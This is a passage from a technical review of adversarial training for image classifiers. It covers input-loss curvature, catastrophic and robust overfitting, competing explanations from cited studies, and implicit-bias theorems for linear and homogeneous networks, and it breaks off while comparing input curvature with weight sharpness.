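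A two-class calculation from the same paper shows why a pattern of medium strength creates a conflict. Suppose the pattern adds $+\beta u$ to images of one class and $-\beta u$ to images of the other, where $u$ has length 1, and the image content contributes at most $\gamma$ in either direction along $u$. A classifier that uses only the component along $u$ has a margin of at least $\beta - \gamma$, so it withstands every perturbation shorter than that. With $\beta = 8$ and $\gamma = 3$, it labels every clean image correctly but is only guaranteed to withstand perturbations up to length 5. To withstand a budget of 6, the network also has to use the image content. With $\beta = 20$, the limit rises to 17, so the pattern alone is enough for that budget.

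To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set $\beta = 8/255$ and $\epsilon = 6/255$ and tested on images with the pattern of their true class, with no pattern and with the pattern of a wrong class. The standard-trained network used only the patterns. It was almost always right when the pattern matched the image's class and almost always wrong when the pattern came from another class. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both for about eight epochs, then collapsed and relied on the patterns instead.

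### Curvature in the same runs

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recorded the average largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian throughout these 30-epoch runs. It rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM, then levelled off under PGD soon after the eighth epoch. At about that point it jumped under FGSM, and it ended 100 times as high as under PGD. The curves had the same shape on unmodified CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

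In a control experiment, they removed the part of every image that lies along the patterns, then added the patterns as before. This makes the patterns orthogonal to the image content, so $\gamma$ is zero. Curvature stayed low under both training methods, and no combination of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ they tried led to a collapse. The table compares this control with the other runs at $\epsilon = 6/255$.

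| Training images | What the network relies on | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2/255$ | Image content | Rises early, then stable |
| $\beta = 8/255$ | Both, until any collapse | Rises early, then levels off under PGD and explodes under FGSM |
| $\beta = 20/255$ | Patterns | Rises little |
| $\beta = 8/255$, orthogonal | Patterns | Low throughout |

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that the network increases the curvature of the loss to combine features. An easy feature is not robust enough alone, so the network has to add harder ones, and extracting them requires a more nonlinear function. With FGSM, the added curvature eventually makes the attack ineffective, and the network can then drop the harder features.

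They support the conjecture in two further ways. They fitted simple linear classifiers to the PGD-trained network's last hidden layer to measure how much information it held about the original images, and found that this information increased along with the curvature. They also constructed a family of datasets in which a linear rule on one coordinate labels every clean point correctly, but some points lie too close to the threshold for the rule to be robust. For those points, a robust classifier has to check whether certain other coordinates contain an odd or even number of ones, which no linear rule can do. The construction proves that robustness can require a nonlinear combination of features, though not that CIFAR-10 requires one.

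### What the controls establish

In the orthogonal control, changing the images kept the curvature low with the same architecture, attack and budget. Adversarial training therefore does not automatically produce high curvature.

The experiment does not show that combining features causes curvature to rise, because removing the overlap also made the task much easier. The network had to learn from the photographs in both runs where curvature clearly rose, and could ignore them in both runs where curvature stayed low. At $\beta = 2/255$ the network ignored the patterns and curvature still rose, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute to combinations of features within the photographs. A simpler reading is that curvature rises whenever a network has to learn a hard task robustly. Their curvature curves for orthogonal patterns use a $\beta$ above $\epsilon$. A curve for a $\beta$ well below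 $\epsilon$ would be informative, since the network would then have to learn the photographs without combining them with the patterns.

Confidence also complicates comparisons of curvature between networks, because higher confidence shrinks the Hessian of the loss. A network that solves an easy task with near-certain predictions would show less curvature than a less confident network on a hard task, even if both were equally sensitive to the image. Measuring normalised curvature instead would remove most of this effect.

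### Robust overfitting

In standard training, training for as long as possible usually does no harm. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that in adversarial training, robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. They named this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it begins shortly after epoch 100, when the usual schedule first cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates.

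The next table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracies under PGD attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. "Best" is the highest value at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | Final | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
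| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The best values are optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set, but the bias is small. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they instead chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images and came within 0.2 points of the best value.

Smoother learning-rate schedules and wider networks also led to robust overfitting. None of the remedies tried, including penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation, was clearly better on its own than stopping early. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 robust overfitting is much less pronounced at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

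The early rise in curvature cannot explain robust overfitting by itself. In the runs of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, curvature rose in the first epochs, when networks are still becoming more robust, and then levelled off under PGD. For curvature to explain robust overfitting, it would have to keep rising late into a long run.

### A feedback loop between curvature and the attack

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, report that curvature increased during multi-step training without catastrophic overfitting. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured curvature as the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues, averaged over 2,000 images. The Hessian at a point misses the kinks in ReLU units, which most of these networks use, so they checked the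 trend against gradient alignment and a network with smooth units, and both agreed with it.

Their explanation of robust overfitting runs as follows:

1. The adversarial loss is the clean loss plus the increase that the attack causes. Minimising it therefore includes ordinary training on clean images.
2. Ordinary training makes the network fit the training images without making the loss around other images any flatter. This part drives the overfitting.
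3. The increase caused by the attack acts as a gradient penalty and holds the overfitting back.
4. As curvature rises, gradients become a worse guide for the attack, and the attack finds less damaging perturbations.
5. The penalty weakens, the slopes grow and the overfitting gets worse. Curvature can also grow further, which weakens the attack again.

The sign of each perturbation determines whether training penalizes the corresponding slope or increases it. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the budget is 0.1. A good attack uses $\delta = (0.1, 0.1)$, so the slope term is $0.1 g_1 + 0.1 g_2$. If training could adjust the two slopes directly, a gradient step of size 1 would reduce them to $(2.9, 3.9)$. An attack that gets the second sign wrong uses $(0.1, -0.1)$, and the same step would give $(2.9, 4.1)$.

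### Testing each step of the loop

Li and Spratling first tested the role of the clean loss. In standard training, as in adversarial training, they found that an attack's effect on the loss grew steadily larger on held-out images than on training images. They then trained with a single-step attack while subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gave a smaller gap between the adversarial losses on training and test images. But subtracting the clean loss also removes much of the training signal for classifying images correctly. At $\alpha = 1$, a network that gives every image the same output brings the training objective to zero and has no systematic gap between training and test images. So the gap may have narrowed because the networks fitted the training data less well.

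They have better evidence that a weak attack increases curvature. They made perturbations with a 20-step attack, weakened them by shrinking them or flipping the signs of some entries, and trained a robust network on the results for one epoch. The weaker the perturbations, the more curvature the network developed. Because they changed the attack strength directly, this supports a causal link from weaker attacks to higher curvature.

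To test the reverse direction, they measured an attack's effectiveness as the loss increase it causes divided by the increase under a 50-step attack. Effectiveness declined during training. It was also lower in networks whose curvature they had increased, either with the weakened perturbations or by adding random noise to the weights. FGSM lost more effectiveness than ten-step PGD. The noise affects other properties of the network besides curvature, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also showed that curvature can defeat a multi-step attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a 50-step attack failed against FGSM-trained networks after their collapse, while AutoAttack still succeeded.

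It is less certain that the loop is strong enough to cause robust overfitting in ordinary PGD training. If the main problem were that the attack weakens, more attack steps should help. Qin and colleagues found that steps beyond the fourth added almost nothing, though they did not design their experiments to study overfitting.

The slope measurements don't fit the loop well either. Li and Spratling found that after the first cut in the learning rate, the slope on the training images fell, while the slope on held-out images diverged from it. A weaker penalty should let the slope grow on the training images too. They list this divergence as something their account does not explain.

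Confidence might partly explain why the slope of the loss with respect to the input can fall on training images while it rises on held-out ones. With two classes, the slope is $(1-p)\|w\|$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class and $w$ is the gradient of the margin. Suppose $\|w\|$ doubles late in training. The slope halves on a training image where $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, but doubles on a held-out image where $p$ stays at 0.6. The network has become more sensitive on both images, yet a penalty on the slope of the training loss would fall.

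### Penalising changes in the class scores

To reduce overfitting, Li and Spratling penalise the change in the class scores between a clean image and its attacked version. Write $f_j$ for the score of class $j$. Their method, AdvLC, minimises

$$\ell(x+\delta) + \lambda \sum_j w_j\,\big|f_j(x+\delta) - f_j(x)\big|$$

The weight $w_j$ is 1 if the change is among the 100 largest in the batch, and 0 otherwise. A batch of 100 images with ten classes has 1,000 changes, so the penalty applies to the largest tenth. The penalty reuses the training attack and needs no second derivatives, so it adds only about 3% to the time for ten-step training.

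They compared it with other methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. Slope is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and curvature is the sum over 20 eigenvalues, both measured on test images at the end of training. CURE is the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the alignment penalty is from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The consistency penalty makes a network give similar outputs for attacks on two differently augmented copies of an image.

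| Training | Slope | Curvature | Best robust accuracy | Final | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 30.9 | 0.117 | 46.50% | 40.42% | 6.08 |
| + alignment penalty | 28.3 | 0.063 | 45.01% | 38.96% | 6.06 |
| + CURE | 17.9 | 0.020 | 46.24% | 42.38% | 3.86 |
| + AdvLC | 18.0 | 0.033 | 48.73% | 45.11% | 3.62 |
| + consistency penalty | 14.8 | 0.026 | 48.11% | 47.66% | 0.45 |

AdvLC raised the final robust accuracy by 4.7 points and lowered the final clean accuracy from 83.58% to 82.23%. Combined with averaging the weights over training, it reached a final robust accuracy of 49.73%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised robust accuracy under a 50-step attack from 19.74% to 22.64%.

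All four penalties lowered the curvature, but curvature does not predict how much a model overfits. The alignment penalty cut curvature almost in half but did not change the fall in robust accuracy. CURE reached lower curvature than the consistency penalty, yet its robust accuracy fell by over eight times as many points. Li and Spratling blame the alignment penalty's failure on its use of the cosine, which ignores the gradient's length, and the slope fell by only 9% under that penalty. The slope is therefore a more likely cause of the overfitting than the curvature. But if the loop were the main cause, the alignment penalty's cut in curvature should have made the attack more effective, and so reduced both the slope and the overfitting.

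By the same measure, a standard-trained network had a curvature of 17.2, almost 150 times that of the PGD-trained network at the end of its run. Robust overfitting therefore happens at far lower curvature than standard training produces.

### Harder training data as a rival explanation

*On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) examines the attacked images instead of the loss surface. The attack depends on the current weights, so the network in effect trains on a different set of images at every step. These images might become harder to generalise from.

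To test this, they saved the weights at many points during PGD training. They used each saved network to attack every training and test image once, and kept the attacked images fixed. They then trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, using standard training, and measured its error on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed low. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, reduced robust overfitting and the error of the new networks.

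Tian and Mao trace the difficulty to how widely the perturbations scatter. Let $Q(x)$ be the result of an attack that starts at $x$. They define the local dispersion as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(x+\rho) - Q(x+\rho')\|_2^2$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent random points in the box of allowed perturbations. If two attacks on a CIFAR-10 image end at opposite sides of the box for a tenth of the pixel values, and agree on the rest, their squared distance at 8/255 is about 1.2. Dispersion increased during PGD training. The attacked images moved closer to the originals on average, but the attacks spread out in more directions.

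They also prove a bound on the difference between training and test loss for classifiers trained on such images. For $m$ images with $d$ pixel values, and a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the part that depends on the attack is

$$\frac{2L}{\sqrt{m}}\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean dispersion}} + \epsilon\sqrt{d}\Big)$$

Dispersion cannot exceed $2d\epsilon^2$, because every attack ends inside the box. Raising it from zero to this maximum therefore multiplies this expression by only 2.4. The measured error on CIFAR-10 grew more than sixfold, which the bound allows but does not explain.

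The retraining experiment also has a possible confound. The attacking network had trained on the training images but not on the test images. Once it has memorised the training images, its attacks on them may look different from its attacks on test images. A new network would then do badly because of this mismatch, and the rising error would be a result of robust overfitting instead of its cause.

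Dispersion is also partly tied to curvature. With two classes and a box inside a single linear region of the network, every sufficiently long attack ends at the same corner, so the dispersion is zero. It grows only when the gradient changes direction inside the box. Tian and Mao conjecture that a more complex decision boundary causes the spread. The disagreement is mainly over how curvature does harm, whether by weakening the penalty on the slope or by making the training images harder to learn from.

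### Later work on the same question

These measurements of curvature and dispersion during multi-step training date from 2022 and 2023. Newer papers take other approaches. Teymourian and colleagues (2026) track the loss surface as single-step training collapses, a failure whose mechanism they still consider poorly understood. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varies the curvature of the network's activation functions.

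Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, base their explanation on differences between images rather than on curvature. They measured how much an attack raised the loss on each CIFAR-10 training image. During training, this increase became larger for the most vulnerable tenth of the images and smaller for the least vulnerable tenth. They argue that training can lower the average loss by letting the loss's slope grow at some images in order to reduce it at others, and that a weak attack makes this more likely. Their derivation omits the curvature term for simplicity.

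Fine-tuning a PGD-trained network with a score penalty on only the most vulnerable tenth of each batch raised robust accuracy under a 50-step attack from 51.78% to 55.95%. It also cut the share of training images whose loss rose by at least 1 under attack from 12.38% to 0.14%. But a network trained with extra data reached 57.68% robust accuracy even though 9.96% of its training images were still that vulnerable, so uneven vulnerability can explain only part of the problem.

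Another possible cause is memorisation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that during adversarial training, networks become highly confident on both the clean and attacked versions of an image. This confidence would also change the measured slope and curvature, so a study of curvature needs to track it.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

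One useful experiment would take a PGD-trained network just before the first cut in the learning rate and continue training three copies of it. The first would train as usual with ten attack steps. The second would get more steps and restarts whenever its attack fell behind a much stronger one, with no limit on curvature. The third would keep the ten steps but add a penalty to hold curvature at its level before the cut. The experiment should compare the copies at equal adversarial loss on the training images, since a network that has learned less also overfits less.

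If the weakened attack is the cause, the second copy should overfit much less than the first, even if its curvature rises. If curvature does harm in some other way, only the third should improve. If all three overfit equally, the cause is more likely to be memorisation that doesn't depend on curvature. A stronger attack may also lower the curvature, so the experiment would have to record slope, curvature, confidence and dispersion in each copy.

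The dispersion account needs a different test, with the training images split into two halves. One network would be trained with PGD on the first half, and its checkpoints would attack the second half and the test images, neither of which it had trained on. A new network would then train on the attacked second half. If its test error still rose after the cut in the learning rate, the attacked images would have become harder to generalise from. If the error stayed flat, the original increase would have come from the attacking network having memorised its own training images.

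## What has been proved about the solution gradient descent reaches?

Experiments on deep networks rarely separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser. For linear classifiers, theorems identify which classifier gradient descent approaches among the many whose adversarial loss vanishes, and a short calculation then gives the curvature of the loss around inputs. The results for deep networks are weaker and concern the size of the weights, not this curvature.

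### The adversarial loss of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its margin on an input with correct label $y$ is $y\,w^\top x$. By the calculation that gave the gradient penalty, an attacker who may change each entry of $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the adversarial logistic loss is

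$$\sum_i \ln\!\Big(1 + e^{-(y_i w^\top x_i \,-\, \epsilon\|w\|_1)}\Big)$$

The quantity in the inner brackets is the robust margin of point $i$. FGSM, and PGD with enough steps to cross the box, both find the worst perturbation exactly, so gradient masking can't occur.

The data are robustly separable if some $w$ gives every training point a positive robust margin. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every robust margin, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. This is true of every direction that separates the data robustly, so which one training approaches depends on the implicit bias.

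If the budget is too large for the data to be robustly separable, this freedom disappears. For the closely related exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* proves that the adversarial loss then has a single finite minimiser, so the objective alone determines the solution. Standard training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights has the same minimiser.

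### The robust max-margin theorem

For robustly separable data, the limit is the robust max-margin direction

$$u = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i \big(y_i w^\top x_i - \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Geometrically, we replace each training point with the box of its allowed perturbations. The direction $u$ is perpendicular to the boundary through the origin that separates the two classes of boxes and lies farthest, in Euclidean distance, from the nearest box. We call that distance $\gamma$.

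The 2019 paper proves convergence to this direction for gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero weights, with inputs of length at most 1 and a small constant step size after the first step. Its main text covers attacks bounded by norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and an approximation argument extends the result to the $\ell_\infty$ box. After $t$ steps, one minus the cosine between $w$ and $u$ is at most of order $1/\ln t$, so the distance between their unit vectors is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

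The condition on the step size requires very small steps. The permitted step contains a factor of $e^{-\epsilon\sqrt d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This factor is about 0.00005 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 10{,}000$.

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, adversarial training does not change the limiting direction. The attack lowers the margin of every unit-length classifier by the same amount, so the robust and standard max-margin directions are the same. Adversarial training can still converge to that direction much faster. If the budget is chosen to suit the number of steps $T$ and is just below the largest that keeps the data separable, the error in direction falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\ln T$ for standard training.

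Feng and Paudice remove the restriction to small steps. For box-shaped budgets and the logistic loss, they prove that gradient descent converges to $u$ with any constant step size $\eta$, and that the distance between the unit vectors is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln \ln t}{\ln t}$$

Their proof splits the weights into a component $v$ along $u$ and a sideways part $r$ perpendicular to it:

1. Each update adds a weighted sum of the attacked training points, with their signs flipped for the class $-1$. Every attacked point lies inside its box, so its contribution along $u$ is at least $\gamma$. Every update therefore increases $v$.
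2. The weight of a point in this sum shrinks exponentially as its robust margin grows. But some point always has a robust margin of at most $\gamma v$, so each step increases $v$ by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\gamma e^{-\gamma v}$. Adding up the steps gives $v \ge \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\ln(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\gamma^2 t)$.
3. The loss is convex, so a gradient step moves the weights towards any reference point with a lower loss, apart from an overshoot limited by the squared length of the step. The squared lengths of all steps have a finite sum, even for a large $\eta$.
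4. Comparing the weights with a reference point whose sideways part is of order $\ln\ln t$ shows that $r$ also grows no faster than that. Dividing by $v$ gives the rate.

Convergence of this kind can take impractically long. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single point with one coordinate equal to 2 and $16T^4$ tiny coordinates, or 1.6 billion of them for $T = 100$. The attack can reverse each tiny coordinate, so a robust classifier should ignore them. But gradient descent keeps moving their weights back and forth across zero, and the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ sums the absolute values of these weights, which keeps the loss high. The construction rules out a convergence guarantee that holds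 for all datasets at once, but it is weak evidence about datasets of ordinary size.

### Two points and a budget of 1/4

Feng and Paudice prove that no faster rate holds in general by using two training points in the plane, $A = (\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $B = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, both labelled $+1$, with $\epsilon = \tfrac14$.

In standard training, the margin is $\tfrac12 w_1 + \tfrac14 w_2$ at $A$ and $\tfrac12 w_1 + \tfrac12 w_2$ at $B$. For positive weights, the margin is smaller at $A$. The unit vector that maximises it points towards $A$, so the standard max-margin direction is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$.

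Under attack, both margins fall by $\tfrac14(w_1 + w_2)$, leaving $\tfrac14 w_1$ at $A$ and $\tfrac14 w_1 + \tfrac14 w_2$ at $B$. The smaller robust margin does not depend on $w_2$, because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of $A$ to zero. For a fixed length of $w$, a positive $w_2$ lowers this margin by reducing $w_1$, and a negative $w_2$ lowers it further, so the robust max-margin direction is $(1,0)$.

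| Direction | Smallest margin | Smallest robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ | 0.559 | 0.224 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each direction falls about 11% short of the maximum on the margin that the other one maximises. The adversarial loss goes to zero as the weights grow along either direction, so minimising it does not rule out the standard direction.

The attack has no effect at zero weights, so gradient descent starts with the update $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1, \tfrac34)$, which is 10 degrees from the standard direction and 37 degrees from $(1,0)$. The weights then grow roughly as $(4\ln t,\ 4\ln\ln t)$. With only these leading terms, the angle to $(1,0)$ is still 11 degrees after a million steps and 7 degrees after a trillion. A linear classifier trained for a realistic time may therefore be far from the limit the theorem describes.

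### The curvature of the selected classifier

As shown in the opening section, the input Hessian of a linear classifier with logistic loss has only one nonzero eigenvalue, $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\|w\|^2$, where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The next table shows how this eigenvalue changes as training lengthens the weights $w = a\,(1,0)$ in the two-point example. The last column gives the normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm.

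| Length $a$ | At $A$ | At $A$ after the attack | At the decision boundary | Normalised, at $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 7.0 | 25 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.000003 | 0.07 | 400 | 40 |

At the decision boundary, the margin is zero and the eigenvalue is $a^2/4$, which grows without limit. At $A$, the margin is $a/2$, so the factor $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ eventually shrinks much faster than $a^2$ grows. The eigenvalue there peaks at about 1.8 near $a = 4.8$ and then falls toward zero, so training eventually flattens the loss at the data while its curvature at the boundary keeps increasing.

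At $a = 40$, the curvature exceeds half its peak only within 0.044 of the boundary. The boxes around $A$ and $B$ come no closer to it than 0.25, so the training attack never reaches this strip. Hessian measurements at the training points would also miss the strip, although the normalised curvature rises throughout.

Standard training on separable data also lengthens the weights indefinitely, so adversarial training is not responsible for this growth. To isolate the effect of direction, we can compare $w = (40, 0)$, which points in the robust direction, with $w = (40, 20)$, which points in the standard direction. Both have a smallest robust margin of 10. The peak curvature, $\|w\|^2/4$, is 400 for the first and 500 for the second. If we shorten the second vector until both have the same adversarial loss, its peak curvature is still higher, at 434.

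This ordering is not specific to the example. Choosing the largest robust margin at a fixed weight length is equivalent to choosing the shortest weights at a fixed robust margin, and the peak curvature depends only on that length. Among linear classifiers with the same smallest robust margin, gradient descent therefore tends towards the one with the lowest peak curvature. The comparison can reverse at the data points. At $A$, for example, the curvature for $(40,0)$ is about 120 times that for $(40,20)$, though both are tiny.

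### How the optimiser and the architecture change the choice

Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean norm, but other optimisers favour other norms. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study steepest descent, a family of methods in which each step lowers the loss as fast as possible for its size, measured in a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. The largest absolute value gives sign descent, which changes all weights by the same amount.

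On robustly separable data, steepest descent with infinitesimal steps on the exponential loss provably drives the ratio of the smallest robust margin to the norm of the weights towards its maximum, where the norm is the one that defines the steepest descent. In the limit, the classifier therefore has, up to scale, the smallest norm among those whose robust margins are all at least 1.

The difference appears even with a single training point, $x = (3,2)$ with label $+1$, when $\epsilon = 1$. For positive weights, the robust margin is $2w_1 + w_2$. The table shows the direction each optimiser selects, scaled to a robust margin of 10.

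| Optimiser | Norm it keeps small | Weights | Peak curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (4, 2) | 5.0 |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute value | (3.33, 3.33) | 5.6 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values | (5, 0) | 6.25 |

All three classifiers have the same robust margin on the single training point, so their adversarial training loss is the same. The differences in curvature come entirely from the optimiser.

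The architecture can have the same effect. Tsilivis and colleagues consider diagonal linear networks, which compute a linear function but store each weight as a difference of two squares, $w_i = a_i^2 - b_i^2$. If $b_i$ is zero, a gradient step changes $a_i$ in proportion to $a_i$ itself, so large weights grow faster than small ones. A small Euclidean norm of the stored parameters also corresponds to a small sum of the $|w_i|$. Gradient descent on this network therefore has the bias of coordinate descent, and in the one-point example it would approach $(5,0)$ instead of $(4,2)$. They prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but they expect the stronger result to hold.

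The attack also affects which classifier is selected. For attacks confined to a box, the selection is equivalent to minimising the optimiser's norm plus a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ that grows with the budget, subject to ordinary margins of at least 1. Near the largest separable budget, the $\|w\|_1$ term dominates and the optimisers select the same classifier. In the one-point example, all three select $(1,0)$ at $\epsilon = 2.5$.

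### When the bias does not suit the attack

Whether a bias helps on new data depends on the attack and the data. Tsilivis and colleagues derive bounds on the robust test error when a linear classifier $w^*$ labels all the data robustly. If the attack can change each input coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, it adds a term to the bound proportional to $\epsilon\|w^*\|_1$ for a bias towards small $\|w\|_1$, and to $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^*\|_2$ for a bias towards small $\|w\|_2$.

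For example, suppose there are 512 inputs and $w^*$ uses only four, with weights of size 1. The first expression is $4\epsilon$ and the second is about $45\epsilon$. If $w^*$ uses all 512 with weights of size 1, both are $512\epsilon$. Gradient descent therefore risks a large penalty when few inputs matter. It can still be the better choice when $w^*$ uses many inputs but each data point has few nonzero entries, because the part of the bound that does not depend on the attack then favours it.

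They tested these predictions on synthetic data with gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. They first measured the largest perturbation budget at which the training data stayed separable, then trained at smaller budgets and recorded the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy.

When $w^*$ depended on only a few inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already generalised better than gradient descent in standard training, and adversarial training increased this advantage. When both $w^*$ and the data were dense, the three methods generalised similarly in standard training. Under adversarial training with few examples, however, their generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, and gradient descent again did worse. The bounds had predicted roughly equal generalisation in this case, so they can show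 that a method may generalise worse, but not reliably by how much. As the theory predicts, the advantage of coordinate descent grew at moderate budgets and faded near the largest budget at which the data are still separable.

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks. They first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 7. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, both optimisers reached 100% robust training accuracy, but robust test accuracy was 4.11 points higher with sign descent, averaged over three random seeds. Sign descent also avoided the robust overfitting that occurred with gradient descent. In standard training, the choice of optimiser made little difference.

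With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent instead generalised better, and its lead grew with larger budgets and fewer training images. So neither optimiser is better for adversarial training in general.

The MNIST result at 100% robust training accuracy is good evidence that implicit bias affects robustness, since both networks fit the attacked training images. It is less clear that this is the bias the linear theory describes, because two networks with perfect accuracy can still have different losses. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the two optimisers produce different input curvature.

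### Deep homogeneous networks

The linear theorem extends partly to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous. For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer one quadruples the output. Lyu and Zhu proved the theorem for homogeneous networks in 2022, and Tsilivis and colleagues restate it. It assumes infinitesimal training steps, an exponential loss that training drives to zero, and worst-case perturbations that stay the same when all the weights grow in proportion.

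Under these conditions, the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to robust margins of at least 1}$$

This is the robust max-margin problem for the weights $\theta$ of a deep network. The problem is no longer convex, so such a point may not be the true minimum. PGD can satisfy the condition on the perturbations, because scaling the weights multiplies the input gradient by a positive number and leaves its signs unchanged, so sign steps from a fixed starting point reach the same perturbation. But the margin at that perturbation can be larger than the true worst-case margin.

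For linear classifiers, shorter weights mean a lower peak curvature, but this can fail once the network is nonlinear. One example is a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and no bias terms. Its output is $px$ for positive $x$ and $qx$ for negative $x$, so it can bend only at zero. If it is trained on $x = 1$ with label $+1$ and $x = -2$ with label $-1$, at a budget of $\tfrac12$, the worst perturbations move the points to $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac32$. The robust margins are then $\tfrac12 p$ and $\tfrac32 q$.

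A hidden unit with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes $|ab|$ to a slope and $\tfrac12(a^2 + b^2)$ to the quantity being minimised. The smallest value of that quantity for slopes $p$ and $q$ is therefore $p + q$. The constraints require $p \ge 2$ and $q \ge \tfrac23$, so the solution is a bent function with slopes $2$ and $\tfrac23$ and a value of 2.67. A straight function with slope 2 on both sides has the same smallest robust margin but a value of 4, so the preference for small weights selects the bent function.

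The attack makes the bend stronger: without the attack, the constraints would be $p \ge 1$ and $q \ge \tfrac12$, and the two slopes would differ by a factor of 2 instead of 3. The bend lies at $x = 0$, beyond the reach of the training attack, much like the curved strip of the linear classifier. An example with one input and two training points can't show what happens in an image classifier, but it does show that keeping the weights small doesn't always make the function straight.

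None of these theorems bounds the input curvature of a nonlinear network trained with finite-step PGD. They describe the direction the weights approach as training continues forever and the loss goes to zero, whereas practitioners often stop early to avoid robust overfitting. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that there is no general formula for the margin left after the worst perturbation, even when the model is linear in fixed nonlinear features of its input. A result on curvature would have to start from the weights reached after finite training and bound how much the input gradient changes across the box, including at the kinks.

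## Do high input curvature and sharp minima in the weights go together?

Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss in the inputs but raises it in the weights. On CIFAR-10, Li and Spratling measured an input curvature almost 150 times lower after PGD training than after standard training. In similar networks on the same dataset, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, found that the weight sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, was much higher after adversarial training. Whether adversarial training finds "flat" or "sharp" solutions therefore depends on whether curvature is measured in the inputs or the weights. Within a single PGD run, however, both can rise.

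Input curvature and weight sharpness are easy to confuse because both are eigenvalues of a Hessian of the same loss, and researchers call both "loss curvature". Plots of the loss surface also look alike whether their axes are directions in image space or weight space.

### A shared factor

The two Hessians also have a factor in common. Recall that the input Hessian of a two-class ReLU network has the single nonzero eigenvalue $p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ the margin in its favour. The weight Hessian contains a matching term, whose eigenvalue is

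$$p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_w m\|^2$$

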